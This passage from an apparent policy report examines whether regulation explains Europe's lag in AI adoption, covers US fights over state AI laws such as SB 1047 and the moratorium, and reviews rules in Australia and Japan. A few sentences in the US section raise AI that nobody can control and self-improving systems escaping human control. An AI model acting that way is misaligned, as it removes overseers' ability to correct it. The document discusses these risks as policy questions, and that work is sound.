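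When the Census Bureau began asking about any business use of AI in November 2025, it found that only 17 percent of firms used it, or 19 percent of those with at least ten employees. That is no higher than the EU's figure from early 2025. But the American question probably misses some use because it does not list specific technologies. In a special survey two years earlier, the Bureau listed 18 of them and found that 8.8 percent of firms used AI in production, against 5 percent under the usual question, though the special survey also covered a longer period. The size of the gap between American and European firms is uncertain, and the worker survey, which used the same question for everyone, is better evidence that a gap exists.

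Europe's lag also seems to be growing. Between the two survey rounds, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by about one point or less in Germany, France and Italy.

Estimates of the gap's effect on productivity vary by method. Workers' reported time savings imply that AI use has raised labour productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 points more in the United States than in the European countries. Bick and colleagues also found that American industries with more AI users had grown faster than their earlier trend. Scaled up to the gap in workers' use, that pattern implies 3.2 points of extra American growth since 2022. They stress that the pattern does not prove that AI caused the growth, and the size of the estimate is a reason for doubt, since it is several times the one based on time savings. Industries that were already doing well may have had more money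 and reason to try AI.

### The part that workforces and employers account for

Price does not explain the gap. When Bick and colleagues wrote, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in the United States and about 20 euros plus tax in Europe, and basic versions were free in both. They therefore looked at who works in each country and for whom, using a standard method that splits a gap into two parts:

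$$A_c - A_{US} = (X_c - X_{US})\,\beta_{US} + X_{US}\,(\beta_c - \beta_{US}).$$

Here $A_c$ is the share of workers using AI in country *c*. $X_c$ describes its workforce, such as the shares with a degree, in each occupation or in large firms, and $\beta_c$ measures how strongly each characteristic is associated with AI use there. The term with $X_c - X_{US}$ is the part of the gap that comes from differences in the workforce. The remaining term is the part that comes from similar workers using AI at different rates.

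As an invented example, suppose that 40 percent of Americans and 30 percent of Italians have desk jobs, and that Americans with desk jobs are 50 percentage points more likely to use AI than other Americans. Italy's smaller share of desk jobs would then account for 0.1 × 50 = 5 points of the gap in AI use between the two countries.

The average European gap was 10.9 points, and differences in the workforce accounted for 6.1 of them. Occupation, industry and firm size made up two-thirds of that part, and age, education and sex made up the rest. Results varied a great deal by country. If Sweden's workforce had the same makeup as America's, its workers would use AI about as much as Americans do, but the same change in Britain would lead workers there to use AI even less than they do now.

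When Bick and colleagues added whether a worker's employer encouraged the use of AI to their analysis, they could account for more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six countries and 67 percent in Britain. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 percent of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10 percent of those who were not encouraged. In the United States, 42 percent of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17 percent in France and 16 percent in Italy.

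Firms that rewarded good performance and acted on poor performance were more likely to encourage staff to use AI. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found a similar link between management and computer use. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that management practices drove most of the AI gap. But the evidence shows only that encouragement and use go together. Some employers may encourage AI because their staff already find it useful.

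A more serious problem for the dispute over regulation is that law can work through employers. If a company's lawyers worry about data protection and advise managers to hold off on AI, its workers will report no encouragement, and the calculation will attribute the gap to the employer. The result therefore shows that regulation need not act on workers directly, but it does not rule out that employers in France have legal worries that employers in Ohio do not.

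Comparing Britain and Sweden gives slight evidence that the AI Act is not the main obstacle. If it were, the unexplained gap should be in Sweden rather than Britain. Britain has no AI Act, yet its workers were about seven points behind Americans in using AI, and the make-up of its workforce explains none of that gap. Swedish workers live under both the AI Act and the GDPR, and the make-up of their workforce explains their whole gap. Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so data protection law could still account for some of its lag, though Sweden's record makes that less likely.

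### Whether rules keep AI models out of Europe

Rules could also slow adoption by keeping products off the market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain.

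The study's 68 cases seem to count the EU and Britain separately, since 11 percent of 375 releases is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 cases. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready. Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than models that handle text.

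GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported that the researchers warned enforcement might create barriers later.

The difference between the EU and Britain is informative because their data protection laws are so similar. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to European regulators being slow to explain how the law applies to language models. If GovAI is right, regulators could have avoided some of the delay by giving clearer guidance, without weakening the law. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design and apply AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute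 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

Europeans did lose some access to AI. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. In 2024 it kept a version of its Llama model that could handle images and sound out of the EU because the rules there were "unpredictable", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. Llama's licence let other companies build on it, so the decision affected European developers as well as users. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the top-ranked model when it came out, reached European users of its website 71 days late, although developers could build it into their own software from the start.

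But delays of this kind cannot explain much of the gap in use. Nearly nine in ten releases arrived on time, and a firm that could not get one model could usually get a rival's. Bick and colleagues also found the American lead growing in their survey of January and February 2026, although the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe in the first five months of that year. GovAI thought American national security policy might by then be the greater barrier, since some companies were offering their most sensitive models only to selected organisations, and US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

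The study also relies on public sources to judge when regulation was the cause. These probably include the companies' own explanations, and a company in dispute with European regulators has a reason to blame them. Any resulting bias would exaggerate the effect of the rules.

### What firms say stops them

Eurostat asks firms that do not use AI why they don't. The share that blames legal uncertainty is more than half or about one in seventeen, depending on which firms are in the denominator.

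In 2025, 53.6 percent of EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it cited a lack of clarity about the legal consequences, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. Firms that had considered AI but did not use it were only 11.1 percent of all firms with at least ten employees, so about 6 percent of all such firms (0.536 × 0.111) cited this reason.

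| Firms counted in the EU, 2025 | Share citing legal uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Considered AI but do not use it | 53.6% |
| All that do not use AI | 8% |
| All with at least 10 employees | About 6% |
| All with 50 to 249 employees | 7.5% |
| All with 250 or more employees | 8.1% |

The 8 percent figure comes from Austria's statistics office, Statistik Austria (2026), which also reports that 86 percent of the firms not using AI had never considered it. The figures for larger firms come from Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*.

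These numbers put a rough upper limit on how much of the lag regulation could explain. About 20 percent of EU firms used AI in early 2025. If every firm that cited legal uncertainty had adopted AI, the share would have been about 26 percent. If every firm that had considered AI and decided against it for any reason had adopted it, the share would have been 31 percent, close to the American projection of 30 percent for firms of the same size. Both estimates greatly overstate the effect of legal uncertainty. Firms could give several reasons, and 70 percent of those that had considered AI said they lacked the expertise, so many of them would not have adopted it even if the law had been clearer.

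"Legal uncertainty" also covers much more than the AI Act, including privacy, copyright and liability for mistakes. The Act came into force between Eurostat's 2024 and 2025 surveys, which allows a crude before-and-after comparison. Among firms that had considered AI, the share citing legal uncertainty rose only from 52.5 to 53.6 percent, while the share worried about breaching data protection rose from 48.8 to 52.7 percent. Two surveys cannot establish a trend, as the AI Council at BCCI points out, but if the Act had worried many firms, the share citing legal uncertainty should have risen more.

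Complaints about barriers are also a poor guide to adoption. Markeviciute reports that 15 percent of medium-sized firms in Denmark and 14 percent in Finland cite missing expertise, among the highest shares in the EU. Yet Denmark and Finland use AI more than any other member states. In Austria, 11 percent of non-users cite legal uncertainty, more than the EU average, although Austrian firms use AI far more than average. Firms probably learn about obstacles by looking seriously into a technology, so many complaints in a country may mean that many firms there have done so.

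### One law, from 5 percent to 42 percent

The AI Act and the GDPR apply in all 27 member states, so neither explains differences between them. Statistik Austria reports the Eurostat figures for firms with at least ten employees.

| Firms using AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 24% | 15% | 28% | 42% |
| Sweden | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Austria | 9% | 11% | 20% | 30% |
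| Germany | 11% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| EU average | 8% | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| France | 7% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| Italy | 6% | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Poland | 3% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Romania | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Much of this ranking was in place in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. Bick and colleagues found that the ranking changed little from one survey to the next, that richer countries used more AI, and that among the few countries with data, better-managed ones did too. This is what we would expect from the history of technology diffusion in the opening section. The 37-point spread between member states is also much larger than any estimate of the gap between the EU and the United States.

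Adoption sped up as the Act approached and came into force. It barely moved between 2021 and 2023 and then rose from 8 to 20 percent in two years. Eurostat added an eighth kind of AI to its list in 2025, but this accounts for little of the rise. Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* (2026) calculates that without the change, Austria's figure would have been 28.9 percent instead of 29.9. In Germany, the share reached 37 percent in 2026, according to *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) from Destatis, the German statistics office.

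AI use differs as much between industries as between countries. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that more than 60 percent of firms in information and communication use AI, compared with generally less than 12 percent in construction, transport and hospitality. The Act's heaviest duties do not fall on construction firms and restaurants. These industries probably use less AI because they have little of the office work that language models do well.

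Comparing EU members with one another cannot reveal a harm that all of them share equally. If the Act had cut adoption by five points in every member state, Denmark would have reached 47 percent without it and Romania 10, and the difference between them would still be 37 points. The spread therefore cannot rule out an effect, but it does show that the law does not hold firms to a low level, since Danish firms under EU law use AI more than American firms do, even on the 34 percent projection.

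Countries outside the EU are the proper comparison, and the evidence from them does not support blaming the AI Act. In Turkey fewer than 10 percent of firms use AI, and in Serbia fewer than 1 percent use it in production. But both countries are much poorer than the EU average, so their low use mainly confirms that income matters.

### How the rules could still slow adoption

The case for blaming regulation is stronger than it appears from the adoption figures, because the surveys count a firm as a user if it uses a single AI tool for anything. A firm that lets its marketing staff write advertisements with a chatbot, but keeps AI away from customer records because of the GDPR, counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Rules could therefore reduce how deeply firms use AI without changing the share that use it.

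Some evidence suggests that regulation contributes to Europe's lag. The American lead in hours spent with AI is much wider than the lead in the share of workers using it. In a survey of Austrian information and consulting firms by the research institute KMU Forschung Austria (2026), 46 percent named data protection and 39 percent named unclear legal consequences as problems in using AI. When firms gave reasons for not using it, the most common, at 52 percent, was that they saw no relevance for their business. Legal worries seem to affect firms that are already trying to use AI more than those that are not. If Comin and Mestieri are right that countries now diverge in how intensively they use technologies, lasting obstacles of this kind matter more than a late start.

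Large firms are another reason for caution. About 55 percent of them used AI in 2025, so the 8.1 percent of all large firms that cited legal uncertainty made up about 18 percent of those not using it. These firms employ many people, and their lawyers know the rules well enough to be put off by them.

Fear of rules that do not yet apply could also discourage firms from using AI. A bank choosing a credit-scoring system in 2025 would expect to use it for years, so it had reason to consider duties that were then due in August 2026. The EU later postponed those duties, but that does not undo decisions firms had already made. This fear should mainly affect high-risk uses, though, and most firms use AI for other things. Among Austrian firms that use AI, 45 percent use it for marketing and sales and 38 percent for management and administration, according to Statistik Austria. Marketing is rarely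 high-risk, and in 2025 a firm that used a chatbot to write advertisements had little more to do under the Act than make sure its staff understood the tool's risks, such as invented facts.

Small firms may not know how little they have to do to comply. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* cites an OECD survey in which 26 percent of small and medium-sized firms said they could not understand the digital regulations they had to follow. Half cited a shortage of skills, and 40 percent cited maintenance costs. The article concludes that regulation is a lesser cause than scarce capital and skills but "not nothing". The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2025), likewise found that firms' main difficulties with AI were a lack of time, a lack of skilled staff and legal uncertainty.

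Regulation probably slows the use of AI in Europe somewhat, both because of what the rules require and because firms are confused about them. Data protection law probably has more effect than the AI Act. Regulation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap with the United States, because much of the gap comes from the kinds of jobs and firms Europe has, and because AI use varies widely among countries under the same rules. Repealing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would therefore bring Europe only slightly closer to American levels of use. Clearer guidance might achieve nearly as much with less risk.

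### What evidence would settle it

To compare American and European firms, the US Census Bureau would have to ask firms with at least ten employees about the same technologies as Eurostat does, and about the same reasons for not using them. If American firms blame legal uncertainty as often as European ones, that cannot explain much of the difference in AI use. Bick and colleagues call for more harmonised surveys, and for official surveys to ask about management and employers' support. It would also help to ask employers who do not encourage AI whether legal advice is the reason, since that would show how much of the "encouragement" gap is due to regulation.

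The AI Act offers a good test because it regulates some uses much more strictly than others. Researchers could follow the same firms for several years and compare a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, with one that carries few duties, such as writing advertisements. If the Act slows adoption, high-risk uses should fall behind the others in the EU but keep pace with them in Britain and the United States. Furman and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for stem cells.

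The postponement of the 2026 deadline offers a way to test whether fear of the rules held firms back. If it did, high-risk uses should have picked up in late 2025, once the delay became likely. But a rise may also reflect firms hurrying to buy before the new deadline in December 2027, because older systems will largely escape the duties. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to see whether purchases fall again after that deadline.

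The effect of data protection law is harder to test, since the law has applied to nearly every firm since 2018. The most promising evidence comes from differences in how regulators enforce it. If adoption rises faster where a national authority has explained clearly how the GDPR applies to language models, unclear law was holding firms back. Eurostat publishes its results only by country, industry and firm size, so these tests require access to individual firms' answers.

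## The attempts to block US state AI laws, 2024–2026

Opponents of AI rules in the United States use the left-behind argument to defend a lead, as Facebook and Google did, whereas Europeans use it to urge catching up. Since 2024 the opponents' main target has been the states, which have written most of the binding rules because Congress has passed no general law on AI. They say these state rules will let China take the lead.

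### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass deaths.

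The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that moving to Texas would not help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. His reply does not answer the warning about China, since a Chinese company could avoid the law by staying out of the state. But Anthropic, which has itself warned strongly about China, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

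The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous and did not consider how people used a model. Earlier that month he had said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI. Fear of losing a lead probably influenced him, though he seems to have worried more about California's lead over other places than about America's lead over China.

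A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that in other states too, the strictest bills had failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

### The ten-year moratorium

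In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the clause's supporters warned of losing the AI race to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

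Senate rules limit budget bills to fiscal matters, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had warned against the European privacy model in 2012, first agreed with him on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on child safety and on copying people's voices, which Tennessee has a law against. She then decided that the exceptions were too weak and proposed deleting the whole clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Cruz voted with her once he had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition to the ban.

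### The executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025) but could not get a ban into the annual defence bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some leftover broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

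A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through lawsuits and federal funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law. By late November no court had settled the question.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on it. The act had required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people, which EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before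 the order, after businesses complained.

### Building the best models or selling them

American politicians who talk about beating China can mean two different contests. Cruz meant building better AI, and so did House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said in September 2026 that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar point at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

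David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators at Altman's hearing that the main factor in winning would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted" in other countries.

State safety laws affect these contests differently. Required testing before release delays a model's sale, but the developer can continue its research in the meantime. Exports depend mostly on price, quality and foreign buyers' trust in the supplier, and mandatory safety testing might even increase that trust. Chip policy also divides the two camps. Selling advanced chips to China spreads American technology but helps Chinese laboratories build rival models, so Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposes export controls and Anthropic supports them.

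Johnson was also arguing against halting AI development, which few state laws have proposed. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have halted it.

### Who promoted the race

Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran ads about the race and warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation.

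Transformer has its own interests, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with AI risk that has close links to Anthropic, as the article discloses. Many people who promoted the race also wanted more government. Under President Biden, fear of China led to controls on chip exports, and under Trump the same fear became a reason to cut regulation. Because that fear has been used to support both policies, it cannot justify either one on its own. A company's financial interest in a warning also does not make the warning false.

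### Abiri's three objections

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules gains very little time. This is his best argument, but it also weakens the case for national safety rules. If a Chinese company can publish an equally capable model a few months later, a Californian law protects people for only those few months. Those months may still be worth having, because hospitals, banks and software companies can use them to fix weaknesses before the capability spreads.

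The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that good rules often speed it up and that investment flows towards regulated markets. But the research he cites comes largely from environmental policy, and a review among his sources concludes only that environmental rules have generally had small effects on competitiveness. Venture investment in Europe fell relative to the United States after the GDPR. Abiri is right that some rules do little economic harm, but he overstates the case when he suggests that rules usually help.

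The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it would expose the country first to cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then to engineered biological weapons, and finally to AI that nobody can control. A country's own companies could cause any of these dangers, so leading the race would not remove them. If both countries drop their safeguards for fear of each other, both become less safe. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation". Collingridge feared the same kind of rivalry between nations.

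### The case that a Chinese lead is dangerous

People who fear a Chinese lead can answer that past catch-up is a poor guide to the future, because a small lead could grow quickly if AI takes over AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and cite some writers who believe the first country to reach that point could dominate the world. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake.

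The danger of losing the lead does not by itself justify blocking state AI laws, because a rule can leave the lead intact. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and wants tighter chip controls instead. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead matters partly because it gives the leader time to make AI safe. On that view, one reason to have a lead is to use some of it for testing. The dispute is then about how many weeks a rule would delay the leader and how many weeks ahead the leader is.

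Rendall and colleagues think racing is the greater danger. They argue that the United States might lose, that the race could trigger a war, and that either side could lose control of the AI it builds. They also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer, and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. However, published plans are limited evidence of what a secretive government intends, and President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology. If American leaders announce a race, China may also decide to compete when it had not planned to.

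### How far behind China is

The two percent gap that Abiri cites comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which is old for a field that changes this fast. The figure also excludes models that companies have built but not released, so the American lead may have been larger.

China lags much further in money and computing capacity. Transformer reports that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. These shortages are far more likely to hold back Chinese laboratories than a state reporting law is to hold back American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are competing instead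 on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines, which is closer to the contest that Sacks described.

Americans also seem to use AI more than Chinese people do, though no survey has asked the same questions in both countries. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37 percent of the population. An American survey that August found that about 55 percent of adults under 65 used it. Microsoft estimated that 28 percent of working-age people in the United States and 16 percent in China used AI in late 2025, but its estimates rely partly on data from its own products and so may miss many Chinese users. It ranked the United States, the leading producer of AI, only 24th in the world in use. China wants to close the gap quickly, and its AI+ plan aims for 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

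SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the United States still leads in building models. This is only a weak test of the warning about China, because the law is mild and has been in effect for less than a year.

### China's own rules

China had binding national rules on generative AI before any American state had a law on frontier models, which contradicts the warning's further assumption that Chinese developers face no comparable burden. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content.

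Abiri shows that competition shaped these rules too. The first draft required every service to have a licence and all output to be true. The final version dropped both requirements, and Reuters judged it far less onerous. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage.

The Chinese rules mainly protect the government's control of information. They do not apply to research or to products not released to the public, and they do not require the tests for catastrophic risk that SB 1047 would have imposed. A supporter of the race argument can fairly say that the rules leave the most advanced research alone. But Chinese companies have closed most of the gap in models while submitting their public services to government checks before release, which is evidence against the claim that such checks must make a country fall behind.

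### Congress in 2026

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would replace state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to plan for risks before releasing new models and given the federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while still letting them regulate how people use the models.

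The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that Illinois lawmakers had just passed their own safety bill. The federal draft met opposition from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, called overriding the states a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing its limits on states.

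Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations, according to Representative Trahan's office (2026). It would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum, so that any stricter state law would remain in force.

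| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years | Senate deleted it, 99–1 |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on developing models, for three years | Published as a draft only |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas | Sent to House committees |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Left for the next Congress |

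Nothing passed before the elections. In September AI companies themselves warned of grave national security risks, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won the House and, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. By 20 November they were debating how to pass safety rules quickly (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

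### Why the argument won some votes and lost others

The argument did best where nobody had to vote on it separately. The House passed the moratorium inside a budget bill of about a thousand pages, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the clause was there and would have opposed it. Newsom and Trump could each act alone. In a separate Senate vote on the moratorium, almost no one voted to keep it. These cases also differed in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

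The moratorium's breadth also hurt its chances. A ban on all state AI laws would have blocked laws against copying a singer's voice or manipulating children, and blocking those would do nothing to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones. Conservatives who wanted to protect children and states' rights therefore joined Democrats who wanted stricter rules. Congress also had no federal rules to replace the state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, said at the 2025 hearing that she wanted to win against China, and in 2026 she still opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

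Later bills addressed both problems, which is probably why they attracted sponsors from both parties. But the argument for limiting the states weakened as the limits narrowed. Large developers already follow many of the practices that the surviving state laws require, so blocking those laws would save developers little time.

The "left behind" argument may be harder to dismiss in 2027. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked his party's leaders to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves without human control. If that is the fastest route to better AI, a ban in one country could set that country back far more than a requirement to publish safety plans would, unless China accepted a similar limit.

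## Australia, Japan and South Korea: AI rules and low adoption

American opponents of state AI laws fear that their country will stop building the best models. In Australia and Japan, the main worry is that people and firms do not use AI enough, regardless of who builds it. Both governments thought this was partly because people distrust AI. If so, safety rules might increase use, contrary to the left-behind argument. The Australian government took that view in 2024 and then dropped the rules it had proposed.

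### Australia's proposed guardrails

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in September 2024, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have to test the systems, tell people about their use of AI and make someone responsible for the risks. The government could add these duties to existing laws, pass a framework law that amended those laws, or pass an Australian AI Act.

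The department argued that low public trust was "slowing adoption by businesses and organisations". Ed Husic, the industry minister, said that more people needed to use AI and that "we need to build trust" to achieve this (Scimex, 2024). The Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, welcomed the proposals as a way to support confidence in AI, but by 2025 it was among the business groups that wanted to delay mandatory rules.

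The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended in August 2025 that the government pause all work on the guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), a law firm's briefing. In its final report that December, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Commission gave three objections:

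- The government had not yet checked which harms existing laws already covered.
- The proposal would have treated every general-purpose model above some unspecified threshold as high-risk, possibly including ChatGPT.
- The guardrails regulated procedures such as testing and record-keeping rather than harm itself, and would have duplicated rules in fields such as medical devices.

The Commission thought AI would probably add about A$116 billion to Australian output over a decade, or about A$26 billion if the lowest forecasts were right. It did not estimate how much the guardrails would have reduced this gain. If they had reduced it by a tenth, the loss would have been A$11.6 billion on the higher figure.

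It relied instead on the costs of the GDPR and on complaints from firms. Some firms complained more about uncertainty than strictness. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know the status and timing of the guardrails, and who would be liable. A finished law could have answered these questions too, though the Commission expected a new law to create more uncertainty until courts had interpreted it.

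The Commission accepted that consistent, reliable regulation can build trust and make firms more willing to adopt AI, but it disagreed with the department about whether new AI-specific rules would do this better than existing laws. Robodebt, a government scheme that began in 2016, illustrates the dispute. It compared income records automatically and sent more than 700,000 debt notices to people who had received welfare, and 470,000 of the notices were wrong.

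The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), from an American think tank often critical of regulation, blamed Robodebt on poor supervision and policy design rather than the technology. That supports the Commission's preference for laws that apply whatever technology an organisation uses. But Robodebt also lacked the testing and human oversight that the guardrails would have required. A duty to test every automated system that makes decisions like Robodebt's, whether or not it uses AI, would fit the case best.

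On 2 December 2025 the government published its plan without the guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) relies on existing laws and a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute, which will test AI and advise regulators. The government still held that Australians would benefit from AI only if they trusted it. In March 2026 the institute was still recruiting, and the government had scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*.

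### Japan's law without penalties

In July 2025 Japan's communications ministry reported that only 26.7 percent of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 81.2 percent in China, 68.8 percent in the United States and 59.2 percent in Germany, according to SoraNews24's *Japanese government urging citizens to use generative AI more* (2025). The Chinese figure is more than double the 37 percent that China's internet agency counted, probably because the ministry's survey reached mainly people who were active online. The order of the countries is therefore more reliable than the exact gaps between them.

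Japan also lagged in developing AI. Private investors put $680 million into Japanese AI in 2023, compared with $67 billion in the United States, $8 billion in China and $4 billion in Britain, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The law firm cites this lag as one reason Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it.

Strict AI rules cannot have caused these lags, because Japan had no AI law at the time. Germans, who live under the AI Act and the GDPR, were more than twice as likely as people in Japan to have used generative AI. In *AIの現状と課題*, slides on the state of AI in Japan, Watanabe (2025) wrote that use was slow because people did not see the benefits, they feared malfunctions, and organisations had few IT staff because they usually hired outside firms to write their software. He still warned that Japan could lose its competitiveness in many fields because of slow use.

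Japan's government based its AI law on *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of two expert panels. The panels cited an international survey in which only 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries. In the same survey, 77 percent of Japanese respondents wanted AI regulation, which was about average.

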